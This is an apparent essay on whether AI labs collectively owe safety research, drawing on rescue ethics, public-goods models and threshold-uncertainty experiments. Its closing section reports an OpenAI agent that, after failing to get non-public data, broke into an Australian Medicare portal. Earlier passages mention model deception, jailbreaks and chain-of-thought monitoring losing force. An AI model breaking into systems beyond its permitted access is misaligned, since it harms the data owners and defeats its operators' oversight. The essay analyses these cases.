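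Schulz points out that under some schemes certain members have nothing to do. The strong thesis amounts to such a scheme, in which one lab does all the research and the others do none. This may be one way to fulfil the duty, but the duty does not require this scheme in particular, so anyone who favours it must show that it is fair to the lab doing the work. Miller's Darren is relevant if the other labs leave all the research to one company simply because it cares more about safety. That assignment is arguably unfair, and on Miller's view an unfair assignment creates no duty of justice.

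Miller holds that each member's first duty is to coordinate, so a lab that refuses to discuss how to divide safety research is already failing in a duty of justice, even if it claims to owe no research until the work is divided. The division doesn't have to be formal. When there are five equally able rescuers and five victims, everyone can see that each rescuer should save one. Labs rarely face a division that obvious, which makes the duty to coordinate more important for them.

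### Five victims and one willing rescuer

Suppose four of those five rescuers turn away. The fifth saves one person and could also save the other four, at a greater but reasonable burden. Miller argues that the fifth has no duty of justice to do so. The four who turned away still have their duties, and these don't pass to the fifth, just as Ben's half of the repair bill doesn't pass to Charles. The car comparison fits this case better than it fit the case of the single bather, because five rescues can be divided among the rescuers, like a bill.

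Miller has two further arguments. The first is that principles of justice tell people what to do on the assumption that others will follow them too. The second is that if the fifth rescuer owed the same duty to all five victims, the four left in the water would have as much reason to sue that rescuer as to sue the people who walked away. Miller finds this repugnant, since saving the four was those people's job.

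Miller still thinks that the fifth rescuer has a very strong reason to continue, and that someone in this position will often have a humanitarian duty to do so. In a similar case, a lifeguard insists on finishing a sandwich and a beer while a bather struggles. A bystander who swims out in the lifeguard's place acts on a humanitarian duty. The bystander had a right to force the lifeguard to go and can demand compensation afterwards, but the lifeguard has no such rights against the bystander.

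*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) reports Liam Murphy's view that nobody ever has to do more than they would if everyone did their part, even when children are drowning. On this view, the fifth rescuer could save one person and leave the other four to die without doing anything wrong. Few people will accept this conclusion, which Miller's humanitarian duty avoids.

At the other extreme, Peter Singer argues that people must give to famine relief until giving more would make them worse off than those they are helping. If everyone gave, £5 each might be enough. But others do not give, and a person who gives more than £5 will prevent more suffering, so Singer concludes that they must give more. On this reasoning, the fifth rescuer must keep going unless that means sacrificing something comparable to a life.

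Critics of Miller point out that if the fifth rescuer had been alone on the beach, justice would have required all five rescues, provided the burden was reasonable. They ask how the presence of four people who do nothing can reduce that duty. Miller answers that the four do nothing only because they choose to. This explains why they are to blame, but not why the people in the water should have a weaker claim on the fifth rescuer when four others nearby refuse to help. Michael Ridge argues that when some rescuers default, the extra burden must fall on either the remaining rescuers or the victims, so fairness among rescuers is not the only consideration.

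Anya Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska also defend duties to do more than one's fair share. Finley describes Karnein as holding that the unfairness counts against those who didn't do their share, for instance in deciding what compensation they owe, but doesn't weaken the duty to take up the slack. Finley mostly agrees and calls such people "burden dumpers", who wrong both the people they fail to rescue and whoever has to do their work for them.

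According to Finley, how much each person must do depends on their abilities, the size of the need, the total burden they can reasonably be asked to bear, and how much others can be expected to do. "Expected" can mean either what others ought to do or what we predict they will do, and the two may differ. If some people are unwilling to help, the remaining rescuers face a greater need, but the unwilling people owe no less than before.

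Burden dumpers may deny that they made any difference. In one of Finley's examples, six children are drowning and three equally good swimmers are present, each of whom can save two easily and three at most. Smith and Jones do nothing, so the third swimmer saves three. Jones argues that even if he had helped, the third swimmer would still have had to save three, because Smith did nothing. Smith can say the same about Jones. Finley replies that each of them helped to cause the extra burden, just as each voter for a winning candidate helps to cause the victory even if no single vote was decisive.

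Miller and Finley both think that the fifth rescuer will often have to continue and that the defaulters remain answerable. They disagree about whether the abandoned victims could complain if the fifth stopped. They may also disagree about whether a third party could force the fifth to go on, though Miller is unsure about cases where helping would burden the rescuer very little and do a lot of good.

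### Labs whose rivals do little research

Governments are a closer comparison to labs than swimmers are, because a government is also an organised body with a budget. In 2013 a boat carrying about five hundred migrants sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, killing more than three hundred. Italy began a naval rescue programme, Mare Nostrum, which Finley credits with saving some two hundred thousand people in a year. Because of the cost, Italy asked the rest of the European Union for help. The EU replaced the programme with Operation Triton, which critics said put border control ahead of rescue. Italy was capable of doing much of the work for everyone, and had done so, but was unwilling to keep paying for it alone.

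Suppose that five equally capable labs face five equally difficult safety problems, all of which must be solved. Four labs put their researchers to work on products. The fifth solves one problem and has the resources to work on the rest. On Murphy's view, it may stop there. Miller's account would also let it stop as a matter of justice, but might give it a humanitarian duty to continue. On Finley's view, it must do at least some of the work the other labs have left undone, and those labs are treating it unfairly. Singer's principle would require it to continue until it had to give up something of comparable moral importance, and a smaller profit would hardly count as that.

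The arguments for continuing safety research when other labs do none seem stronger, provided there is a limit on what a lab must spend. People whom an unsafe model might harm need the same protection whether four other labs are idle or do not exist. But a lab that spent everything on its rivals' share might have nothing left for testing its own models.

If the fifth lab solves two more problems and then runs out of money, two remain unsolved. The other four labs are at fault for this, but the fifth is not. Finley judges a swimmer who saves two of three children and is too exhausted to save the third in the same way. Only the able swimmer who stayed on the shore wronged that child. So a lab can defend itself by showing that it could not reasonably have done more, but not just by showing that it did its share.

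If the fifth lab solves all five problems, the release clause applies, but the four idle labs may still owe it part of the cost, like the farmers who shared a well. Unlike idle swimmers, who gain nothing from a rescue, the idle labs can use the fifth lab's methods in their own products.

L. J. Cohen, another critic of demanding duties, worried that a duty to take up the slack would tempt people to neglect their own share. If a lab knows a more conscientious rival will step in, it may feel safer doing nothing. Finley's distinction between the two kinds of expectation answers the moral part of this worry, because predicting that a rival will do the work does not reduce what a lab owes. But Finley does not claim this removes the temptation.

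### Anthropic's decision about pausing

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had applied whether or not other labs paused too. The decision is a useful test of the arguments about what a lab owes when others default, because a lab that pauses while its rivals carry on appears to be doing more than its share. But it concerned restraint rather than research, so it does not show how much safety research the company owes.

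That depends on what a lone pause would achieve. Lawford-Smith imagines three friends who come across a broken-down car that takes three people to push. Two of them dislike the driver and sit down. The third has no duty to push alone, and at most has a duty to push if the others will. If a pause makes the world safer only when all the leading labs join in, Anthropic was in the third friend's position and did not owe what it gave up. A lone pause might even make things worse if less careful companies took the lead.

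But a lab's models may also be dangerous in themselves. If Anthropic had a model that it could not make safe, pausing work on it would remove that danger whatever OpenAI did. The pause would be like saving the one victim Anthropic was responsible for saving. Neither Murphy nor Miller thinks that other people's failures excuse anyone from doing their own share. A lone pause would probably achieve something, but much less than a joint one, and how much it would achieve is an empirical question.

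Collins argues that people who need others' help must do what they reasonably can to let the others know that they would play their part. If the others still refuse, they at least know that they alone have failed. Even a lab that is entitled to refuse to pause alone would therefore have to say publicly on what terms it would pause along with its rivals, which requires little sacrifice.

Conditional offers have the weakness that Schwenkenbecher identified in the case of the two hikers. If every lab promises to pause only when the others do, they can all keep their promises without any of them pausing. A unilateral commitment avoids this problem, so it was a loss when Anthropic gave up its commitments, even if the company was entitled to do so. Murphy's and Miller's arguments about fair shares concern what people owe when they have promised nothing extra, whereas Anthropic had made a promise.

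The argument that acting alone is pointless is much weaker for safety research than for pausing. Shone and Dunlap's findings about neurons are useful whether or not any other lab publishes. A lab could therefore be right not to pause alone and still have a duty to do some of the safety research that its rivals neglect.

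## How much safety research is enough

A sufficiency duty ends once enough people have acted, so it needs a standard for what is enough. With the fallen tree, everyone can see when the road is clear. Safety research has no such obvious standard, and whether labs have done enough depends largely on how their work combines. Partial contributions sometimes add up, as when ten people each give a tenth of the price of a lifeboat, but they don't when ten people can each swim only halfway to a drowning bather.

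### How contributions combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the total of what everyone provides. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it may instead depend only on the largest contribution, or only on the smallest. Some goods also appear only when the total reaches a fixed amount. If x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n labs, and X is the resulting level of safety for everyone, the formulas are:

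- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Threshold: X = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T, and X = 0 otherwise

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate three ways individual efforts can combine to protect a city. If the city has one wall and its strength depends on the builders' combined effort, the sum matters. If the wall is uneven and attackers climb over the lowest point, the weakest link matters. If the city has several walls and only the highest counts, the best shot matters. A bridge illustrates a threshold, since one that needs ten spans is useless with nine.

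Suppose labs A, B, C and D contribute 8, 3, 2 and 1 units of safety research, and the threshold is 10. The table shows the result, and what changes if A stops or D does more.

| Contributions of A, B, C and D | Best shot | Sum | Threshold of 10 | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 2, 1 | 8 | 14 | met | 1 |
| 0, 3, 2, 1 (A stops) | 3 | 6 | not met | 0 |
| 8, 3, 2, 3 (D rises to 3) | 8 | 16 | met | 2 |

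If A stops, everyone is worse off under all four formulas. D's two extra units raise the sum by two, leave the best shot unchanged, and raise the weakest link by only one, because C then contributes the least.

The release clause works differently in each case. If only the best shot counts and 8 units are enough, A's work releases the other three labs. With a threshold of 10, A's work is not enough alone, but A and C together reach it exactly, so B and D didn't need to contribute. If the weakest link sets the level, no lab can release another, because even if A contributed 80 units, the level would still be 1. If contributions simply add up, there is no natural stopping point, so somebody has to judge when another unit is no longer worth producing. The strong thesis therefore holds only if safety research is a best-shot good, or a threshold good that one lab can provide alone.

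If a fifth lab joins and contributes nothing, the best shot is still 8 and the sum is still 14, but the weakest link falls to 0. Varian derives the more general result that adding people makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest link.

Many goods lie between these types. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight. If all the weights are 1, the result is the sum of the contributions. If the smallest has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the result is the smallest contribution, as with a weakest-link good. With weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, the four labs reach 3.75. Two extra units from D would add 1.5, or 0.75 each, while A's eight units add about 0.3 each. Effort by the least careful lab is worth more per unit, but A's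 work still adds to the total.

Hirshleifer also showed that voluntary contributions tend to fall further short of what the group needs when only the best shot counts than when contributions add up, and less far short when the weakest link sets the level. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with players who moved one after another, and the results strongly supported the theory. A player who holds back in a weakest-link game lowers the level for everyone, including themselves, whereas in a best-shot game somebody else's effort may be enough. The volunteer's dilemma is a best-shot game. So labs are most tempted to leave research to one another when one lab could easily do it for everyone.

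### Sorting the four kinds of safety work

People have applied these categories to AI for at least a decade. In a post on government-led AI projects, the research group AI Impacts (2016) treated the technical problems of safety as a "single best effort" good, like defending the Earth against an asteroid. It grouped restraint by the countries developing AI with the non-use of nuclear weapons, as goods that depend on everybody holding back. Blomquist and colleagues suggested that a breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, might be a best-shot good. They thought that standards for assessing safety need many contributions, and that basic monitoring is a weakest-link good because unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone. These classifications are based on analogy rather than measurement, so each kind of safety work needs a closer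 look.

A published method is usually a best-shot good. If two labs release tools for detecting deception, everyone can use the better one, and the other is useful mainly as a check or for cases the better tool misses. Findings about different things are more like a sum. One study may explain how a model stores names and another how it plans ahead, and a researcher who has read both knows more than one who has read only one of them.

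But a large total can still leave a necessary problem unsolved. Suppose that a safe model requires solutions to three problems, and that the best work on them scores 8, 8 and 0. The total is 16, but the model is still unsafe. X is then the lowest of these best scores, or X = minⱼ maxᵢ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is lab i's work on problem j. Al-Ghazali's towns, with their many jurists and no doctor, fit this formula. One lab could do enough alone, but only by doing good work on every necessary problem.

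One competent tester may be enough for any one model, whether the lab itself or an outside organisation such as METR. But testing across models is a weakest-link good, because the one model that nobody has tested may be the dangerous one.

Safeguards look like a weakest-link good when the threat is deliberate misuse. Somebody who wants help with a weapon can try every company's model and use whichever refuses least. If four equally capable models have filters of strength 8, 3, 2 and 1, the public has little more protection than the weakest filter gives. That filter matters less if its model is much less capable than the others.

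One objection to classing safeguards as a weakest-link good is that people can sometimes protect themselves from others' carelessness. Hirshleifer's main example of such a good was flood protection on a low island, where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast and the sea floods everyone over the lowest one. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that a cautious resident could also build a dyke along the inland edge of their property. This is wasteful. If two owners split a square island, the cautious one would build three side-lengths of dyke and the neighbour two, for a total of five, when four would be enough if they cooperated. A bank can similarly protect itself by strengthening its computers against hackers who use a careless lab's model. People can do much less on their own against an engineered epidemic, so the weakest-link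 formula fits that danger better.

Restraint is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a weakest-link argument to explain why the company no longer promises to pause alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive gave a similar reason for dropping unilateral commitments, saying that competitors might be "blazing ahead". The policy adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a best-shot argument, because a careful lab would be giving up research that everyone could use. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both arguments, though that doesn't make either wrong.

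*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead adds up the labs' risks, since a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. Suppose that four labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is about 34%. If one lab removes its own risk entirely, the figure falls to 27%, and if all four halve theirs, it falls to 19%. Restraint by one lab therefore helps, but less than a common rule would, as the paper also finds.

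The result changes if one lab is much more dangerous than the others. Suppose three labs each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the fourth has a 30% chance. The overall risk is about 32%, and the three careful labs could lower it only to 30% however hard they tried. Restraint is therefore close to a weakest-link good when most of the danger comes from one lab, and closer to a sum when the labs are about equally dangerous. This makes Anthropic's argument much stronger if one competitor is reckless than if all four labs are similar.

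When safety depends on the weakest link, each party needs its own minimum standard. Varian shows this for the law of damages. Making a party pay for every failure, however careful it was, does not generally produce the right level of effort. A negligence rule can produce it, because a court sets a level of due care and only those who fall below it have to pay. This supports the weak thesis, which leaves testing and safeguards to each lab.

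The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an attempt to set such a minimum. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026 and agreed to safety controls and audits. But it has no penalties, and it doesn't bind other companies, which could still produce a dangerous model.

### Three hard cases

Sometimes a safety method works only on the models of the lab that invented it. If that is true of A's 8 units, B, C and D can't use them, and the best work available to them is B's 3 units. The best-shot formula should therefore count only the part of each contribution that carries over. For lab i, this gives Xᵢ = maxⱼ(tᵢⱼxⱼ), where tᵢⱼ is the share of lab j's work that is usable on lab i's models. If half of A's work carries over, the others have 4 units, and if all of it does, they have 8. If no lab's work carries over to any other, each lab has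 an individual duty to do its own safety research.

Nobody can tell from a paper alone what that share is. For instance, Shone and Dunlap drew examples from Meta's Llama, so OpenAI would have to repeat the work on its own models to learn whether the same holds there. So before B can stop working on a problem that A has solved, B has to try A's solution. Trying it is a small piece of research that B would still be obliged to do under either version of the thesis.

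If A never publishes a method, the other labs are in the same position, with B's 3 units as the best available. But A could easily fix this by publishing, and B cannot know that there is anything to fix. So secret work releases no lab from the duty. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly warns that when companies neglect research on deployed systems, essential safeguards stay inside separate corporate projects and knowledge does not spread.

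Labs sometimes have a reason for secrecy other than competition, because sharing some safety research could make anyone's models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues see this risk in much alignment research and in scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems that people cannot easily check, but not in work such as testing protocols and incident-handling procedures. They suggest sharing the riskier work through trusted intermediaries or disclosing only part of it. If lab A shares a method with B and C but not with D, it can release only B and C from the duty to develop one.

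The hardest case is a method that stops working on the next generation of models. When A's method fails, the best shot falls from 8 to 3 even though nobody is doing less. This can happen to methods that rely on reading a model's chain of thought, because newer models are better at solving problems without one, as Lindsey reported of Claude Mythos 5.2.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* does not account for this problem, because it assumes that safety knowledge keeps protecting later and stronger AI models. In its calibration, a year of safety research at 5% of a lab's computing power cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If a new generation of AI models made half of that knowledge useless, the figure would be about 60%, because danger falls exponentially with knowledge, so halving the knowledge means taking the square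 root of 0.36.

A lab can therefore discharge the duty only for the models its work covers. This makes safety research more like keeping a road open during a storm than lifting one fallen tree. A lab that stopped its research because a competitor had solved a problem in 2026 would still need people who could check whether the solution worked in 2027.

### When nobody knows the threshold

So far everyone has known that the threshold is 10. Suppose instead that the labs know only that it lies between 10 and 20, with every value equally likely. Their 14 units then have a 40% chance of being enough. D's two extra units would raise this to 60%, and only a total of 20 would guarantee that the threshold is met.

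*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined how people behave in such a situation. In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game for real money in groups of ten. The students did not know that the game was about climate change, and nothing in it depends on the climate.

Each of ten players could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each player, so a cheap chip gave the group €0.50 but returned only half its price to the buyer, which created the usual temptation to free-ride. In the basic version, every player also lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips, of which at most 100 could be cheap ones. An equal share was 15 chips, at a cost of €6. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and announced how many chips they intended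 to buy, but neither statement was binding.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game with ten groups each. When players knew both the threshold and the loss, eight groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups did. When they knew the loss but the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, only one group bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and its chance was 7%. When both were uncertain, three groups had a chance, of 20% at best. All twenty groups in the last two versions suffered the loss.

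Players were also much less reliable when they didn't know the threshold. With a known threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold and a known loss, groups proposed about 166 chips on average, pledged about 158 and bought only 77, and 82% of players bought fewer than they had pledged. The most common choice was still to buy ten chips, the number available at the lower price. Labs in a similar position might keep doing the safety research that costs them little, or that also improves their products, and neglect the rest.

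Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty it takes to cause this and tested the result with 500 students. A player whose group is about to reach the top of the range can save €0.95 by skipping one expensive chip (its €1 price less the €0.05 it would have returned). If the range is 10 chips wide, skipping one adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing €15, an expected cost of €1.50, so the player should buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected cost is only €0.75, so the player gains by skipping it. The dividing line is a range about 15.8 chips wide, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net price of a chip.

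| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss (of ten) | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The change between the second and third rows is abrupt, as the theory predicts. Reducing uncertainty from 100 chips to 20 would have barely affected whether groups succeeded, but reducing it from 20 to 10 made a large difference.

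Nobody knows even the range within which the necessary amount of safety research falls. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which measures safety will require. This resembles the hardest condition in another experiment, reported in the working paper *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, where some players knew neither the threshold nor how likely its possible values were. All groups succeeded when the threshold was known. Uncertainty generally made results worse, and not knowing the probabilities was especially harmful. It helped when players signaled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

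These results may not apply well to labs. The students were equal in wealth and played for small sums, while labs differ greatly in wealth and can watch each other's publications for years. Contributions in the games also add up, so the results are more relevant to findings that accumulate than to a single breakthrough.

A more serious objection is that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than losing €15, and the dividing line moves outward as the loss grows. With a threshold between 100 and 200, buying a full share would have made sense for a player who stood to lose €95 or more. Perhaps labs have so much at stake that they would cooperate despite the uncertainty. But the formula includes only the loss to the player who decides, and a company that ignores harm to outsiders can lose no more than its own value. A lab may also give up a lot by contributing if it has to take its best researchers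 and computers away from its products.

### The coordination gap

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that labs' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. The capacity to respond is a public good, since many people benefit from it while the burden falls on whoever slows development or keeps resources in reserve. Mengesha cites Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 experiment as evidence that cooperation collapses when "the location or consequences" of a dangerous threshold are uncertain.

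Uncertainty about where the threshold lay ruined cooperation, but all ten groups in the 2012 experiment succeeded when the consequences were uncertain. Experts disagree widely about how bad an AI catastrophe would be. This evidence suggests that their disagreement need not stop labs from cooperating, as long as the labs can agree on how much safety research would prevent one.

Mengesha argues that the collapse happens because players who are unsure what others will do expect too little from them, and proposes a Scenario Response Registry to address this. A public authority would describe possible crises, and labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps.

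Such a registry could help when the parties already want to act and only need to know each other's plans. But the players in the experiments saw everyone's pledges before they bought any chips, and they still failed when the range was wide. Outside the dividing line, a player gains by holding back even if everybody else is certain to contribute, so knowing others' plans cannot remove the incentive to hold back. Mengesha also suggests that companies post bonds and lose them if they fail to act as promised. This looks more useful because it makes holding back more expensive. Barrett and Dannenberg likewise recommend enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

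Labs could also try to narrow the uncertainty by replacing the question of how much safety research is enough with smaller ones. For example, people can test whether a published method detects deception in every current frontier model, even when outsiders try to defeat it. If labs agreed on such a standard, each could see when a competitor had done enough on that problem. Missing the standard would not itself cause a disaster, so the standard would not deter labs the way a known tipping point does, and they would still need some outside pressure to meet it.

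Any remaining uncertainty about the threshold is a reason not to stop. Under the standard that Miqdadi describes, a person may stand aside only with good grounds for believing that others have done enough. If the threshold lies between 10 and 20 units, a total of 14 doesn't give a lab such grounds, because it is more likely than not to be too little. Together, the labs would owe 20 units, or as close to that as they could reasonably get. A lab that has contributed 8 units would therefore be far from releasing any lab from the duty, even though it has done more than the other three combined.

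## Capability and risk creation as reasons why a lab must act

A sufficiency duty binds only those who can act, so a villager with a broken arm does nothing wrong by leaving a fallen tree on the road. Both the strong and the weak thesis therefore depend on which organisations are capable of safety research. They also assume that a lab has the duty because it is capable, but critics can reply that it has the duty because it creates the danger.

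### What makes a lab sufficiently capable

A company can train a highly capable model without being able to do much safety research, because the engineers who raise a model's test scores may not know why it sometimes deceives people. Safety research needs access to models that have the problem being studied, computing power for experiments, skilled staff, and the freedom to publish.

What a lab needs to do safety research depends on the task. Goodfire was able to study neurons, but it could not test an unreleased OpenAI model unless OpenAI let it.

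Capability must also include what a lab could reasonably obtain. Otherwise a rich lab could escape the duty by dismissing its safety researchers. A lab that keeps a finding secret for commercial reasons is still able to publish it. So a lab is sufficiently capable of a piece of research if it has, or could get without unreasonable sacrifice, the models, computing power and staff to complete it, and could publish enough for other labs to use the result.

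In 2026, anyone can download a model about three months behind the best public ones, so independent researchers and smaller labs can study many of the same problems after a delay. But they most clearly lack access to models that another lab is still developing, and to the records of what those models did in training. Governments lack this access too. Australia has an AI Safety Institute, but its government learned only in September 2026, from OpenAI, that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June.

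A lab can give outside researchers access to its models. According to *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, Anthropic has let selected researchers use Claude since 2022, before the model went on sale. But the lab decides who gets access, so outsiders who depend on it are capable only for as long as the lab allows.

Many experiments need only a small model, so computing power is less of an obstacle than it sounds. But a university cannot train a frontier model, and a smaller lab may need most of its computers for its own products. A large government could pay for both computers and staff, so it counts as capable of much research that it may not be doing.

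Skilled people have been scarce even at the leading labs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers was holding back progress on alignment, and that they had far more promising ideas than people to work on them.

Outsiders such as university researchers can usually publish what they find, whereas Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally keeps to itself any research that makes models more capable. Some safety research also makes models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, which makes the model both better behaved and more valuable. Anthropic considers this safety research but noted that people in the field still debate whether it is. The organisations with the best access to models may therefore have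 the least freedom to share what they learn.

### Cheaper research and the number of capable actors

AI agents may be easing the shortage of staff. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether agents could find ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). The researchers worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, but they used small open models from several developers, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, as the ones to be corrected.

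For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

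closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it left any benchmark unimproved.

The agents found a method that worked for every failure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reported in its summary of the study that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%.

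Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

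Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. In an earlier study by Anthropic, 800 hours of automated research cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the cost of training models. Wen and colleagues released their code, and in *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton released another agent that reduces safety failures with little human help.

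Many more organisations can probably do this kind of work now that research is cheaper. A university group with a few graphics processors and a few thousand dollars could attempt it. The group would not be limited to tiny models, since Chen and colleagues also ran agents for a week on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together.

However, people already knew how to measure every failure in the study. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise if a problem is too new to have a benchmark. New problems will often appear first in the most advanced models, which outsiders can't see.

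In another of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The early version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Access still matters, because an outside group could buy the use of Sonnet 5 but could not have repeated the experiment without the unfinished version of Opus.

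If more organisations are capable, more of them can discharge the duty, but the liability clause also covers more of them when nobody does the work. If a known flaw in OpenAI's models went uncorrected and a university could have found the remedy for $1,000, the university would be at fault along with OpenAI. Few people would think the two equally to blame, which suggests that blame doesn't depend on capability alone.

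### Capacity, causation and blame

In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), David Miller discusses ability to help as one possible ground for assigning responsibility. Collins (2016) defines several grounds in *Distributing States' Duties*. An agent is causally responsible for someone's situation if it contributed to it, and morally responsible if it is to blame for it. An agent has the relevant capacity if it is especially able to put the situation right. Collins also lists benefiting from the situation and belonging to the same community as the person in need.

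Suppose a lorry drops a load of gravel on the village road because a strap snapped. If the driver checked the straps properly, he is causally responsible but not to blame. If he skipped the check, he is morally responsible too. A farmer who owns a digger had nothing to do with the accident but can clear the road fastest.

Both grounds can apply at once. The farmer should perhaps clear the gravel tonight, before someone crashes into it, and the driver should pay for the fuel. If the driver was careless, he also owes the village an apology and should use better straps. When a tree falls in a storm, nobody caused the problem, so capacity is the only ground for a duty to act. The comparison with a fallen tree therefore makes the strong thesis look better than it should, because it leaves out anyone who created the risk.

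Labs can also owe very different shares of the work depending on whether they divide it by capacity or by causation. In the earlier example, three labs that divided sixty research projects by computing power owed thirty, twenty and ten. Suppose the smallest lab is careless and creates four times as much danger as each of the others. If the labs divide the projects by danger, they owe ten, ten and forty. The smallest lab may be unable to complete forty projects, but it could pay the others to do some of them. Collins, writing about states, defends dividing the cost of a duty according to where the duty came from. Labs would find it hard to do this exactly, because nobody can measure each lab's share of the danger very precisely.

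The reason someone has a duty also affects how much it can require of them. *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (Rulli and Millum, 2014) examines the standard view that anyone who can prevent serious harm with minimal sacrifice must do so. Rulli and Millum doubt that the duty stops there, since many people think a man should push his expensive sports car in front of a train to save a child on the tracks. Professionals have stronger duties within their own field. A lifeguard must do more than a passer-by to help a drowning swimmer, but no more than a passer-by to help someone in a burning building. Rulli and Millum trace these extra duties to the profession's history, an implicit contract with society, and the fact that people choose the job.

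A lab that attracts staff and investors by presenting itself as careful has arguably chosen such a role. Anthropic might then owe more safety research than an equally capable lab that never made safety part of its identity. If only roles mattered, a lab could owe less by promising less, which would be an unwelcome result. Causal responsibility prevents this, because a lab's models are just as dangerous whatever it has promised.

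### The objection that labs create the risk

The main objection to treating safety research as a collective duty is that labs are more like the lorry driver than the farmer. It has three premises:

1. Labs are not bystanders, because they create risks by building and running their models.
2. Whoever creates a risk owes care to the people exposed to it.
3. Another party's good work does not fulfil that duty.

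If all three are true, one lab's safety research cannot release another lab from its own duty of care.

The first premise is hard to deny for the dangers of a lab's own models. A lab that builds a dangerous model has created that danger, even if a competitor would soon have built something just as dangerous. The premise is less clear for dangers that arise from competition among labs, which every lab contributes to and none controls.

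That difference also matters for the second premise. In *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, Jubb discusses the view that people who contribute to a collective harm have special responsibilities to its victims and should share the cost, but doubts that it holds in general. Such doubts are less of a problem when one company's agent does the damage, because no one has to work out who contributed what. Even then, the premise does not settle how much care is enough. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, but we still let people drive and ask them to slow down near schools.

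Whether the objection defeats the thesis depends on the third premise, which is true of only some good work. A restaurant can rely on scientists' discovery that heat kills bacteria, but it still has to cook its own chicken properly. If a customer falls ill, the restaurant can't defend itself by pointing to the excellent kitchen next door.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia shows what only the lab that runs a system can do. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal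 and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

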